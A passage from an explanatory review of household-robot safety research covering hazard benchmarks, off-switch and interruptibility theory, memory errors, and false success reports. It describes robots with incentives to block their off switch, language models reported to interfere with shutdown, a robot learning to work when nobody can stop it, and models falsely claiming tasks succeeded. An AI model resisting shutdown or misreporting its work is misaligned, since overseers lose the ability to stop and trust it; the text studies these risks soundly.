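All three models were good at cleaning up afterwards and poor at preparing beforehand. Lu and colleagues suggest that the list of past actions explains the difference. If the list contains "turn on the stove", a model can infer from the text alone that the stove needs turning off, but it has to look at the scene to spot the oil bottle. If so, the high scores in the last column may not carry over to the kitchen at 08:25, because the owner turned on that hob and the robot's list of its own actions doesn't include it. The benchmark doesn't cover this case, because only the robot changes anything in its simulated homes.

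The team then varied the reminder. When the prompt required the model to list the hazards before planning, GPT-4o removed 44.8% of them before the risky step, up from 16.7%. But it finished only 53.8% of tasks, down from 81.3%, and the share it finished safely stayed at 33.8%. When the prompt stated the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o met 94.1% of the "before" conditions and finished 67.5% of tasks safely. So it could usually deal with a hazard that someone had pointed out, and its main weakness was finding hazards by itself.

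The percentages in the last two columns count only hazards whose risky step the robot reached, so one Qwen model could score 100% on "before" conditions with the exact reminder while finishing 1.8% of its tasks. The models are also old, and the reference plans have at most 15 steps. The scoring rule sets no deadline for hazards that the robot must remove afterwards, so a robot could leave the hob on through several other jobs and still pass. In a real kitchen that delay matters, particularly if someone interrupts the robot before it turns the hob off.

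### Missing a hazard or getting the order wrong

An unsafe plan can come from failing to see a danger or from putting the steps in a dangerous order. *SafeMind* (2025) has separate tasks for each. Its perception tasks pair a harmless instruction, such as "Turn on the microwave", with two images, one showing a safe scene and the other a cat inside the microwave. Its ordering tasks give three or four jobs that become dangerous in the wrong order, such as heating a pot before filling it with water.

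All seven models in the study did better on the ordering tasks than on the hazardous scenes. GPT-4o gave safe answers in 61.1% of the ordering tasks but only 19.1% of the hazardous scenes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 64.3% and 23.6%. This fits the IS-Bench result that the models handled hazards much better once the text named them. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate failing to notice a hazard from failing to reason about it. A model that starts the microwave may have missed the cat, or it may have recognised the cat and failed to connect it with the instruction. The scenes were also AI-generated still images, and GPT-4 judged the answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between them.

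Planning parts of a task separately can make a robot more likely to carry out steps in an unsafe order. One agent design in the study splits a task into subgoals and plans each one independently. Using GPT-4o, this design was safe in only 15.1% of the ordering tasks, far below GPT-4o alone. The plan for each subgoal may have been sensible, but the danger lay in the order of steps across subgoals. A robot that replans part of a task at 09:00 and another part at 09:20 could have the same problem.

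*SafeMind* also tested time limits, such as pouring in the oil no more than two steps after switching on the stove. Every agent broke these limits more often than it broke rules about order or forbidden states.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written versions. When controlling a robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the situations to provoke failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a home, but it does show that a model can have the right rule about knives and toddlers and still break it.

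### Butter-Bench and knowing when an errand is over

*Butter-Bench* (2025) tested how well language models could control a real wheeled robot to bring someone butter. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, ran the experiment. The model could drive, turn, wait, dock at a charger, take photographs, consult a map and message people on Slack. One part of the errand required it to wait until the user confirmed taking the butter. This step is easy to overlook in a plan because the robot doesn't move, but if it leaves too early, the user doesn't get the butter.

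The best models scored 40%, while people steering the same robot with the same controls averaged 95%. The models did worst at planning routes with several steps and at understanding what the people around them needed.

These results date from October 2025, and at least one of the abilities they depend on has improved a lot since then. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests how well models can draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1, Gemini 4 Carbon now ties with people at 0.586. The 40% therefore probably understates what current models could do with the robot. But the floor plan doesn't change while the model draws it, and the model doesn't have to wait for anyone, so the newer test provides little evidence about the social half of the errand.

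### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid a stop

So far, people have been able to interrupt the robot whenever they liked, but in theory a goal can give a robot a reason to prevent this. A robot that always picks the action with the highest expected tidiness would block its off switch if the kitchen would be messier without it, as long as blocking the switch didn't sacrifice more tidiness than it saved. The robot would do this even without fear or a wish to survive. A standing goal strengthens the reason, because switching the robot off would prevent every future day of tidying as well as the current job.

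Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, the robot is uncertain about what the person wants. It has an action in mind that is worth $U$ to the person, and it knows only how likely different values of $U$ are. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait while the person decides. A person who knows $U$ will let the robot continue if $U$ is positive and switch it off if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth the average of $U$ with all the negative cases replaced by zero:

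$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. For example, suppose that clearing the table is worth +10 if the owner has finished with it and −20 if the jigsaw is still in progress:

| Robot's estimate | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs one time in ten |
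|---|---|---|---|
| 70% finished, 30% in progress | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 99% finished, 1% in progress | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

In the first row, the robot does best to wait, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. In the second, the robot is so confident about clearing the table that the person's mistakes would do more harm than their knowledge would do good, so it does better to go ahead without giving them a chance to object. The robot's incentive to accept a stop depends on it staying uncertain and on the person choosing well.

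The model also assumes that the robot's only goal is to do what the person wants and that waiting has no drawbacks. Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that designers can get the robot's initial assumptions wrong. A robot with a faulty model of human preferences may become certain of the wrong thing and ignore the switch when people need it most. A more practical problem with physical robots is that the person has to know what switching one off would do, and someone pressing the button from the next room may not know that the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

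*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns from rewards and can either sort boxes indoors or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot therefore gets less reward outdoors and may learn to stay inside even on dry days, which nobody intended. The paper proposes treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's choices, and designing the learning so that overrides don't change what the robot eventually learns.

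Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the reward $r$ plus the value of the best action available next, while a similar method called Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is an action in it, $Q$ is the estimated value, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces a poor action on the robot, Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, but Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change.

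The proof describes what the robot learns in the long run, if it keeps exploring every situation and interruptions leave it enough room to do so. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour during the first month in someone's home. Because the remedy makes the robot learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it, the robot also has no reason to prepare for an interruption, for instance by putting down a pan before going near a person who may stop it.

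Neither theory is a very good description of a planner built on a language model. Such a planner doesn't calculate expected values with an explicit formula, and its weights usually stay fixed while the robot works. Even so, language models in some experiments have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and researchers disagree about why. This is one reason to build a stop mechanism that doesn't depend on the planner.

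A robot with fixed weights can also adapt to interruptions through its memory. Suppose the harness has stored that the owner stopped the vacuuming on three mornings while working at home. The planner may then schedule the vacuuming for when the owner is out. That could be what the owner wants, or it could mean that the robot now does the job when nobody is there to stop it. The three stored records would be the same in both cases.

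## Episodic memory and the errors it brings

The three records of interrupted vacuuming are part of the robot's episodic memory, which stores what happened in particular events, where and when. A model's weights can contain general knowledge, such as the fact that hobs get hot, but only a record written after deployment can contain the fact that this hob was off at 08:00. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) warned that such a memory could make an agent harder to understand and control.

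A robot needs these records because it can't see a whole house at once, but they can be wrong in several ways.

### How a robot writes, finds and updates a record

The 08:00 entry about the hob might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| What happened | Looked at the hob; all four knobs at zero |
| Where | Kitchen, robot standing 1 m in front of the hob |
| When | 08:00 |
| Evidence | One image from the head camera |
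| Source | The robot's own observation |
| Last confirmed | 08:00 |

The harness has to select which moments to save as entries. According to *Worth Remembering* (2026), earlier robots saved episodes at fixed intervals, on triggers specific to one task, or indiscriminately. A robot that saves one image a minute can miss someone turning on the hob, and one that saves everything has far more to search through later. The paper proposes saving an event when it is surprising, meaning that it changes the robot's representation of the scene a lot. A robot that expected the hob to stay off and saw someone turn it on would then save that moment.

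*Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot that saves images from its four cameras with its position and the time. The robot also converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software compare the image with a written description. When someone asks for a red stool, the robot converts the request into an embedding too, retrieves the images with the closest embeddings and has a vision-language model check them. The robot treats a confirmed match only as a place to go and look.

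A robot that searches its memory for the scene most like the present one can miss the record it needs. In a simulated test in *Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to recall which closed drawer held an object. Choosing the most similar-looking past scene found the useful record in none of 211 cases, probably because that record showed the drawer's contents, which were hidden in the present scene.

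Updating a record can mean replacing it or adding a newer one beside it. A memory system by Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, does both. One part holds the latest known place and state of each object, and another keeps past events in order. For the hob, the first part would change to "on", and the second would still contain the check at 08:00. (Who may read or delete these records is a matter for the controls on the robot's memory.)

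### Four errors

A robot's memory can mislead it in four ways, which call for different remedies:

| Error | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | The hob was off at 08:00, and someone turned it on at 08:20 | Looking again before acting |
| Record false from the start | Glare hid a knob at 08:00, and the vision model reported "off" although the hob was on | A second sensor or a view from another angle |
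| Missing record | A shelf wobbled when the robot put a pot on it, but the robot saved only "pot on shelf" | Saving what an action revealed as well as whether it succeeded |
| True record in the wrong context | A white mug was fine in the microwave, so the robot heats another white mug that has a metal rim | Checking which object, place or person the record is about |

An expiry time helps with stale records, but a false record is wrong from the moment the robot stores it. A true record can pass every accuracy check and still be used in the wrong context.

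*eMEM* (2026) borrows tests from cognitive psychology to tell some of these errors apart. Some questions use lures, things that would fit a scene but were never in it, and others test whether the robot can tell where a piece of information came from. The paper's memory system scored 80.8 out of 100 over 988 questions, 19 points more than a plain search through stored records. The questions test memory in simulated homes, so the score doesn't show what a robot would do with a wrong answer.

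### When Memory Lies: old records on a changed grid

In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured what happens when a model acts on stale records. They used a simple game on an 8×8 grid representing a frozen lake, where about a quarter of the squares are holes. The model has to walk from one corner to the opposite corner within 50 steps, and it dies if it steps into a hole.

The model's memory has one line of text for each of the 64 squares, for example that (2,5) is frozen ice and safe to walk on. Every line is correct when written. The experimenters then turn some ice into holes and some holes into ice, always leaving a route to the goal. They use three patterns of change: a few scattered squares, clusters of neighbouring squares, and pairs of squares that change during the walk. The cluster changes make about nine of the 64 lines out of date.

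At each step, the model sees the whole current grid and picks a direction. Sun and Zhang compared four ways of giving it the old records:

- **No memory:** the model gets only the current grid.
- **Raw memory:** it gets all 64 records, including the stale ones.
- **One self-check:** before setting off, it reads all the records once and removes those that contradict the grid.
- **Batch filter:** it checks the records ten at a time, and checks them again whenever the grid changes.

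Four models played 50 maps with each pattern and each type of memory, five times over, which makes 12,000 episodes with the grid given as text. With clustered changes, they died in these shares of episodes:

| Model | No memory | Raw memory | One self-check | Batch filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
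| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o died more than two and a half times as often with raw memory as with no memory, although it could see every hole in both cases. Its fatal walks averaged 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones. On one map, a record still marked square (5,4) as safe after it had become a hole, and GPT-4o walked into it on step 9. With that record filtered out, it went around the hole and reached the goal on step 26. With no memory, it used all 50 steps without reaching the goal.

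The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o, an old model, reached the goal in only 28.8% of episodes without memory, while Qwen, which plays much better, lost little from having stale records. GLM's figures deserve some caution because two different procedures, the self-check and the batch filter, gave identical results under all three patterns. Still, raw memory led to more deaths than no memory in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and pattern.

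The batch filter removed most of the extra deaths for GPT-4o. Sun and Zhang then replaced the filter's judgements with the correct answers and detected no further improvement. Some of the remaining deaths were on squares whose stale record the filter had already removed. In those cases, the hole was visible and no record contradicted it, but GPT-4o still stepped into it, so better memory could not have prevented those deaths.

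#### The same check with images

In a separate task, Sun and Zhang asked six models to label each record as valid or stale, once with the grid as text and once as an image. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged records that really were stale) and recall $R$ (the share of stale records that the model flagged):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With text, the four models from the walking test all averaged above 0.88 out of 1. With images, Qwen still scored 0.887, but Claude's score fell by 0.134, GPT-4o's fell by 0.598, and GLM scored 0.067.

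GLM seems to have repeated its records without using the image. It flagged 5.0% of the records that correctly marked a square as safe and 4.5% of those that wrongly marked a hole as safe. It reported complete confidence every time. In one case it described a square as light blue ice when the image showed a black hole. Qwen read the same images well, so the images were clear enough.

A robot checks its records against camera images, which are much messier than a coloured grid. GPT-4o's 31.6% with the text filter is therefore probably too optimistic an estimate for a robot with similar vision. In a small walking trial that used images, with 30 episodes per condition, the filter brought no consistent benefit.

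#### A test where memory had little to offer

The current grid was always complete and correct, so a record could at best repeat what the model already saw. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the model was at least as safe without memory as with filtered memory. The game measures the harm from stale records well but can't measure any benefit from good ones. Its filter also works only when the square that a record describes is in view. At 08:25, the robot in the kitchen may be facing away from the hob, which would leave it nothing to compare its record with.

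Luo and colleagues built the opposite kind of test, in which the robot can no longer see the fact it needs. A simulated robot sees which of two drawers holds an object. After other episodes in the same scene, it has to choose one of the closed drawers. Without memory, it picked the right drawer in 53.0% of 202 cases, about as often as by guessing, and completed 39.1% of the tasks. With memory, it picked the right drawer every time and completed 74.3%. The remaining tasks failed because the arm didn't carry out the correct choice.

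In a version with stale records, the robot was right in none of the 97 cases where a later event had changed the answer, which is worse than guessing. When a fact is hidden, a stale record can therefore send the robot to the wrong place every time, even though a good record can take it from chance to a perfect choice.

This test used carefully prepared text records and a simple rule for reading them, but other robots keep their memory as numbers inside a trained network. Luo and colleagues tested this kind of memory in a task about remembering colours. When they changed stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer can represent, 11.9% of the outcomes changed. Swapping a record for one with the same colour changed 13.1%, and swapping it for one with a different colour changed 14.2%. The memory affected what the robot did, but the effect had little to do with the colour in the record.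 The robot saw the colour again before acting and still performed close to chance, so this is weak evidence about robots that perform better. If the result holds for them, correcting a false fact in such a memory may not correct the robot's behaviour.

### What robots forget

Stale records are not the most common memory error in household tasks. Liang and colleagues read through 100 failed simulated runs by two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, and looked for the main cause of each:

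| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Forgot a visual detail, such as where an object had been | 35% |
| Did not record what an action had revealed, such as a locked drawer | 31% |
| Overlooked a change in the surroundings | 18% |
| Did not apply earlier experience to a new case | 7% |
| Other causes | 9% |

The two most common causes, both kinds of missing record, account for about two thirds of the failures. Missing records of what an action revealed matter especially for safety, because a camera often can't supply the information later. For example, a loose shelf looks like a firm one, so a robot that doesn't record that the shelf wobbled may put the next heavy pot on it.

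The team then built a benchmark of 2,554 episodes, each of which gives the model a history of events and then a task that depends on them. In one, a book moves from a bed to a box and then to a desk, and the robot later has to fetch it. Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 64.2% of the tasks.

The researchers also examined 400 failures by GPT-5.4-mini, 100 from each of the benchmark's four groups of tasks. In 61.3% of them, the first mistake was to act on a memory that the history contradicted, for example by going to the bed for the book. This happened even though the model's input contained the whole history as text, including the newer information. Because the team sampled equal numbers of failures from each group, the percentage doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

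When the team added as many old images as would fit into the model's input, its success rate on 800 episodes fell from 36.6% to 26.2%, and the time per decision rose from 4.1 to 39.1 seconds. A delay that long is itself a danger in a kitchen with people in it.

Organising the records into separate memories for places, events and scenes worked better, raising the same model's success rate from 35.3% to 58.9%. But a memory system can reduce one error and increase another. TeleMem, an existing system, raised the success rate on tasks about changed objects from 25.8% to 72.0% but lowered it on tasks about failed actions from 19.0% to 4.2%. An average score would hide that the second robot keeps pulling at the locked drawer. Liang and colleagues counted failed tasks and repeated errors but did not measure harm.

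### Has the chair moved, or did the robot miss it?

A robot can correct an outdated memory by looking again, but the second look can also be wrong. If the robot returns to where it remembers seeing a chair and doesn't detect one, either someone has moved the chair or the robot has failed to recognise it.

Shrote and colleagues studied this with a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in one indoor workspace. They took 256 images, of which 63 showed one of four targets clearly enough for a person to see it. The robot's vision-language model missed the target in 21 of the 63 (33.3%) and never reported a target that wasn't there. It found an orange traffic cone every time and missed a person in one of 16 images, but it missed a blue office chair in 66.7% of the chair images.

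A robot might try to settle the matter by going back several times. Suppose it starts with a belief $p_0$ that the chair is still there, and misses a chair that is there with probability $m$. If every visit is independent and the robot never sees a chair that isn't there, its belief after $n$ misses should be:

$$P(\text{still there}\mid n\text{ misses})=\frac{p_0\,m^n}{p_0\,m^n+(1-p_0)}$$

With $p_0$ at 95% and $m$ at one third, six misses reduce the robot's belief that the chair is still there to about 2.5%.

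But the visits were not independent. The team sent Spot back six times to each of eight viewpoints from which a person could see the target. On 90% of the return visits, the result was the same as on the visit before. At all three viewpoints for the chair, Spot missed it on all six visits. When the researchers took the objects away and repeated the visits, Spot again recorded six misses at each of those three viewpoints, so counting misses there can't show whether the chair is present. If the robot can never recognise the chair from a certain viewpoint, then $m$ is 1 there, and six misses should leave its belief at 95%.

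The team tried several workarounds. Broader descriptions, such as "the chair" instead of "the blue office chair", recovered 11 of the 21 missed targets, but asking for "the chair" also made the robot accept a different chair. Showing the model an old photograph of the target next to the new view didn't help in the difficult cases.

Their solution was to have the robot judge only whether a record is worth another trip, not whether the object is still there. After one failed visit, the robot marks the record as suspect and no longer drives straight to that place. It counts a further failure separately only if it has moved at least half a metre or turned at least 20 degrees. It never deletes the record, and seeing the object again restores it. In three trials with a stool that the team had removed, a robot that forgot its earlier failed visit chose the old location every time, while a robot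 using the new method always chose somewhere else to search. The three trials share one history and tested only the choice of destination, so they don't show that the robot finds things faster.

For safety, a robot should also need more evidence to discard a record of a hazard than a record that a place is clear. Any doubt about whether a place is still clear is a reason to stop relying on the record. But if the robot has recorded broken glass on the floor, failing to see the glass is a poor reason to drive through, because glass is hard to see. A robot that applied the same rule to both records would forget such hazards too quickly.

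### Harmless records that add up

Each error so far involved a single record about a particular object or place. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as ordinary records pile up over thousands of tasks. They call it temporal memory contamination when memory from earlier, harmless tasks makes an agent behave less safely in later ones, without any attacker.

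One example is an assistant in a medical practice. It stores notes about a patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. The notes were true and the assistant had good reason to store them, but it used them to answer a different patient.

The team ran an email assistant with memory on a real mailbox from Enron, covering the months before the energy company collapsed. Violations rose over time, but they also rose for an assistant without memory, because the emails had become more sensitive. Counting violations over time would therefore not show that memory caused them.

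The researchers therefore kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory:

1. They replayed the first 200 interactions to an agent, saved a snapshot of its memory, and did the same after 400, 600 and so on.
2. They asked the same 40 test questions with each snapshot, without letting the agent store anything new.
3. They asked the same model the same questions with no memory at all.
4. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

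They tested eight memory designs this way. The share of questions with a violation usually rose as the memory grew. On two synthetic sets of about 4,000 interactions each, the share reached roughly 30% to 50% for designs that search widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that uses only recent records. The upward trend largely remained when they shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order.

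Designs that retrieve summaries also tended to do worse. Summarising accurate records can produce a false one. In one case, the assistant had processed two emails that offered employees severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000. It stored these as a range for European staff, then told a third employee to expect £20,000, though nobody had offered that amount.

The percentages don't show how often this happens in practice, because the team chose its test questions from harmless ones that had already led at least one design to a violation. Questions picked at random showed the same upward trend at lower rates. An AI judge decided which answers were unsafe, and it agreed with human reviewers in about 91% of 855 cases.

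The team also tested coding agents that keep their notes in plain files. In each of 20 tests, the agent had earlier written a note, such as a health-check procedure, that would expose passwords if the agent followed it. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine developer work to the memory. Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and platform, although the dangerous note stayed the same, and no agent pointed out the problem.

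### What would have to hold for robots

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested office assistants and coding agents, not robots. A home robot would have the same problem only if its memory kept growing across unrelated jobs and it retrieved old records that only seemed relevant. Its planner would also have to base a movement on one of those records, and the checks on the skill and the robot's protective functions would have to allow that movement.

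The last condition most separates a robot from an office assistant, which commits a violation as soon as it produces an unsafe sentence. Protective functions could catch some of a robot's errors, such as an arm moving too fast near a person, but probably not a wrong errand. For example, a robot might have stored that a grandfather takes two white tablets from the left-hand box at breakfast. If a guest then asks for a painkiller, the robot could bring the guest the same box while moving safely.

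There is some evidence that robots perform worse as unrelated memories accumulate. Rathi (2026), in *RoboMME-Interference*, showed simulated robots a demonstration, added between zero and seven unrelated sessions to their memory, and then gave them a task that depended on the demonstration. The best system succeeded in 45.3% of the tasks with no unrelated sessions, 19.3% with seven, and 18.2% with an empty memory.

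The unrelated sessions therefore removed almost all the benefit of this robot's memory, but they didn't make it worse than a robot without memory. The office assistants, by contrast, became less safe than the same model without memory. The difference may come from the test's design, since Rathi deliberately left out sessions that contradicted the demonstration. The tests also measured task success, not safety, and the robots were much weaker at memory tasks than GPT-6 Astra.

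The loss was also easy to reverse. When Rathi added a step that picked out the session most similar to the robot's current view, success stayed between 43.6% and 44.7% however many unrelated sessions there were. In this test, the robot's view always resembled the demonstration, which made the right session easy to find. In a home, the record that looks most similar may be about a different mug from the one the robot needs.

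A direct test of how memory affects safety would give a robot the same instruction in the same room with its memory from the first day, the first month and the first year, and with no memory, and count its unsafe actions each time. A related safeguard is to control which stored beliefs may justify an irreversible movement. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found no robot benchmark that scores this control.

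### Memory as a safety aid

A robot without memory would have no stale records, but it would also forget the pan on the hob as soon as it turned to the sink. A camera shows only part of a room at a time, and many hazards stay dangerous when they are out of view. Robots can also learn from accidents if they remember them.

*Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026) gives a robot's planner a memory of past violations. Each record holds the command, the scene, the harm and the time. For example, a record might show that pushing a vase broke it. When a new command resembles an old violation, the system blocks the command and has the planner generate another. It also turns repeated cases into general rules, such as not pushing fragile things.

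| System | Safe | Task completed | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Memory of violations | 94% | 97% | 3% |

This was a workshop study with 50 scenarios, and Zhao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. The gap between 94% and 78% is about eight scenarios. The researchers started the memory with ten violations, and the system works by recognising commands that resemble them. It may offer less protection when the command sounds harmless and the danger is elsewhere in the room.

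SafeMem, by Li, Lang and colleagues (2026), is meant for hazards elsewhere in the room. The robot builds a graph of the objects it has seen and how they relate, such as a cloth lying next to the hob. Before each action, a language model uses this graph to check for risks, including ones currently out of the camera's view, and sends an explanation of any risk to the planner, which then makes a new plan. Li and colleagues report that SafeMem safely completed substantially more tasks than other planners on IS-Bench, the household test with hidden hazards, and on a real robot. The method still depends on the robot having seen the cloth and on the language model recognising that a cloth next to a hob is dangerous.

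*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a graph and measures how much each part of the system contributes. After every action, a vision-language model updates only the part of the graph around the objects involved. The system then uses a set of rules to check the robot's next intended action against the graph. If a rule applies, the planner receives a short instruction, distilled from earlier attempts, on how and when to remove the hazard. Otherwise it receives nothing, which keeps the robot from becoming overcautious.

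On IS-Bench, the system raised GPT-4o's rate of safely completed tasks from 35.3% to 66.2%. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B gave these results:

| Version | Finished the task | Finished it safely | Removed hazards after the risky step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the memory system | 69.3% | 18.4% | 46.2% |
| Full system | 71.3% | 48.7% | 89.4% |
| Graph rebuilt from scratch at every step | 68.7% | 40.0% | 72.3% |
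| Past cases without distilled instructions | 68.0% | 21.3% | 42.0% |

The third row is the best evidence that remembering hazards that are out of view helps. When the robot rebuilt its graph at every step, the graph lost a running tap once it was out of view, and the robot removed fewer hazards. Rebuilding the graph also introduced new mistakes, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The last row shows that stored cases help little unless the system distills them into instructions. At first, even those instructions had bad timing, and the robot would turn off a tap before it had filled the cup.

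All of these results come from a simulator, and the rules cover only the kinds of hazards that Sima and colleagues had described in advance. Only the robot changes anything in IS-Bench's homes, so a tap it left running will still be running when it comes back, and keeping the old entry is always right. In a home with people, the same graph would still contain the 08:00 entry "hob off" at 08:25, even if someone had turned the hob on in between.

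## How sensing, plans and memory pass errors to one another

The "hob off" entry in memory is harmless until the planner uses it to decide where to put the tray. The danger is greater if the resulting plan gives the robot no reason to look at the knobs.

A robot's sensing, memory and planning form a loop, so an error in any one of them can spread to the others. The harness stores what the cameras observe, and the planner uses the stored entries to choose the next step. That step determines where the robot goes, and therefore what the cameras observe and the harness stores next.

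Gao and colleagues describe an error by a robot using ReMEmbR, a system that stores captions of the robot's camera images with the place and time. The captioning model had described a water fountain as a "silver machine". When someone later asked for a soda machine, the robot drove to the fountain.

That error was easy to discover because it led the robot right up to the fountain. The robot will often discover a wrong entry about a cup's location in the same way, when it arrives and finds no cup. But a wrong entry like "hob off" stays wrong because it seems to settle the question, so the robot doesn't check the hob.

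### How the tray ends up on a hot hob

Suppose the hob has solid electric plates, which can be hot without glowing. The accident then needs no broken part and no unusual decision:

| Time | What the robot does | What is true in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Sees all four knobs at zero and stores "hob off" | The hob is off |
| 08:20 | Works with its cameras facing away from the hob | A person turns on the front plate and leaves to answer the phone |
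| 08:25 | Looks for a flat surface for the tray and retrieves "hob off" | The plate has been heating for five minutes |
| 08:25 | Plans to put the tray on the hob, without a step for checking the knobs | The plan's main precondition is false |
| 08:26 | Sees that the surface is clear and lowers the tray | The tray touches a hot plate |
| 08:26 | Confirms that the tray is resting on the hob and the gripper is empty, then stores "tray put away" | Both checks are correct, and the plastic is softening |
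| 08:27 | Leaves for the living room | Nobody is watching the tray |

Checking the knobs again just before the arm lowers the tray would break this chain. A one-minute limit on the age of the hob entry would have required this check, because the entry was 25 minutes old.

Several other sensible checks would not have helped. The entry was true when the robot wrote it at 08:00, so checking it then would have found nothing wrong. Comparing it with other records would have found no conflict, because the robot had no record of the person at the hob. The check after placement passed because it covered only the tray and the gripper. More reasoning would not have helped either, because it would have started from the same entry, which was false by then.

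The harness could also defeat the age limit by accident. At 08:26 the robot saw the surface of the hob but not the knobs. If the harness marks the whole hob entry as "last confirmed 08:26" because the robot was there, the old reading of the knobs appears fresh, and a second tray at 08:27 would pass the age check too. The harness should renew only the part of the entry about the surface.

Checking the hob again would not help if someone turned it on after the robot had left, so a worktop would be a better place for the tray even when the hob is off.

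### Why a false success is worse when the robot stores it

If a robot wrongly reports that a job is done and stores that report, it crosses the job off its list, starts on steps that depend on it, and has little reason to go back and look. A model that stores nothing between calls can make the same mistake, but its next call can start from a new image.

Gao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AGM*, studied robots that had to repeat an action a set number of times and then press a stop button. In one simulated run, the robot had to put five cubes in a bin, and its second grasp missed. If its memory had counted attempts, it would have counted the miss and the robot would have stopped one cube short. The team reports that robots with such a memory can do worse than robots with no record of progress.

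Their system counts a step only after checking its physical result. For a grasp, it tracks points in the image to see whether the object rises with the gripper. For a placement, a small trained network compares images from before and after the release. If a grasp fails, the count stays where it was and the robot tries again. The team tested this on a real arm, with ten trials for each number of repetitions:

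| Success on the real robot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube onto a target, no record of progress | 100% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cube onto a target, checked record | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cubes into a bin, no record of progress | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cubes into a bin, checked record | 100% | 100% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The robots with a checked record also received their instructions one step at a time, which may explain part of their gain in the table. The table does not measure the harm caused by an unchecked record.

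How strict the check should be depends on which mistake the robot can undo. If the robot wrongly rejects a cube that is already in the bin, it adds another and spoils the count. The system therefore accepts a drop into the bin when the estimated chance of success is only 5%, but requires 50% for a cube on an open target, because the robot can pick that cube up again. In simulation, using one threshold for both lowered success on the bin task from 84% to 74%. For a pan near the edge of a worktop, accepting a bad placement is the worse mistake.

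The system also records a step as complete after a check has rejected it two or three times in a row, so that the robot doesn't get stuck. That is reasonable when the robot is counting cubes, but if it is handling a hot pan, it should call a person instead.

A stored record of success can also become false later. *REMM* (2026), which its developers tested in 51 trials on a physical robot, uses a memory designed to withdraw a "satisfied" condition and whatever depended on it when new evidence contradicts the condition, and to schedule a repair. This can work only if the robot receives the new evidence.

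### How often robots wrongly report success

Current frontier models often report success after failing. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 30 tasks, such as building a row of dominoes, using simulated robot arms. Each model decided when it had finished, and a separate program scored the physical result.

| Result in simulation | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
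|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that ended with a claim of success | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| Claims of success that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| False claims made without looking again | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims that a fresh judge detected | 70.2% | 80.9% |

The fresh judge saw only the final images that the robot's own model had already received. For Astra, the judge was the same model without the task history. The evidence of failure was therefore usually available to the model that had done the task, but that model didn't use it.

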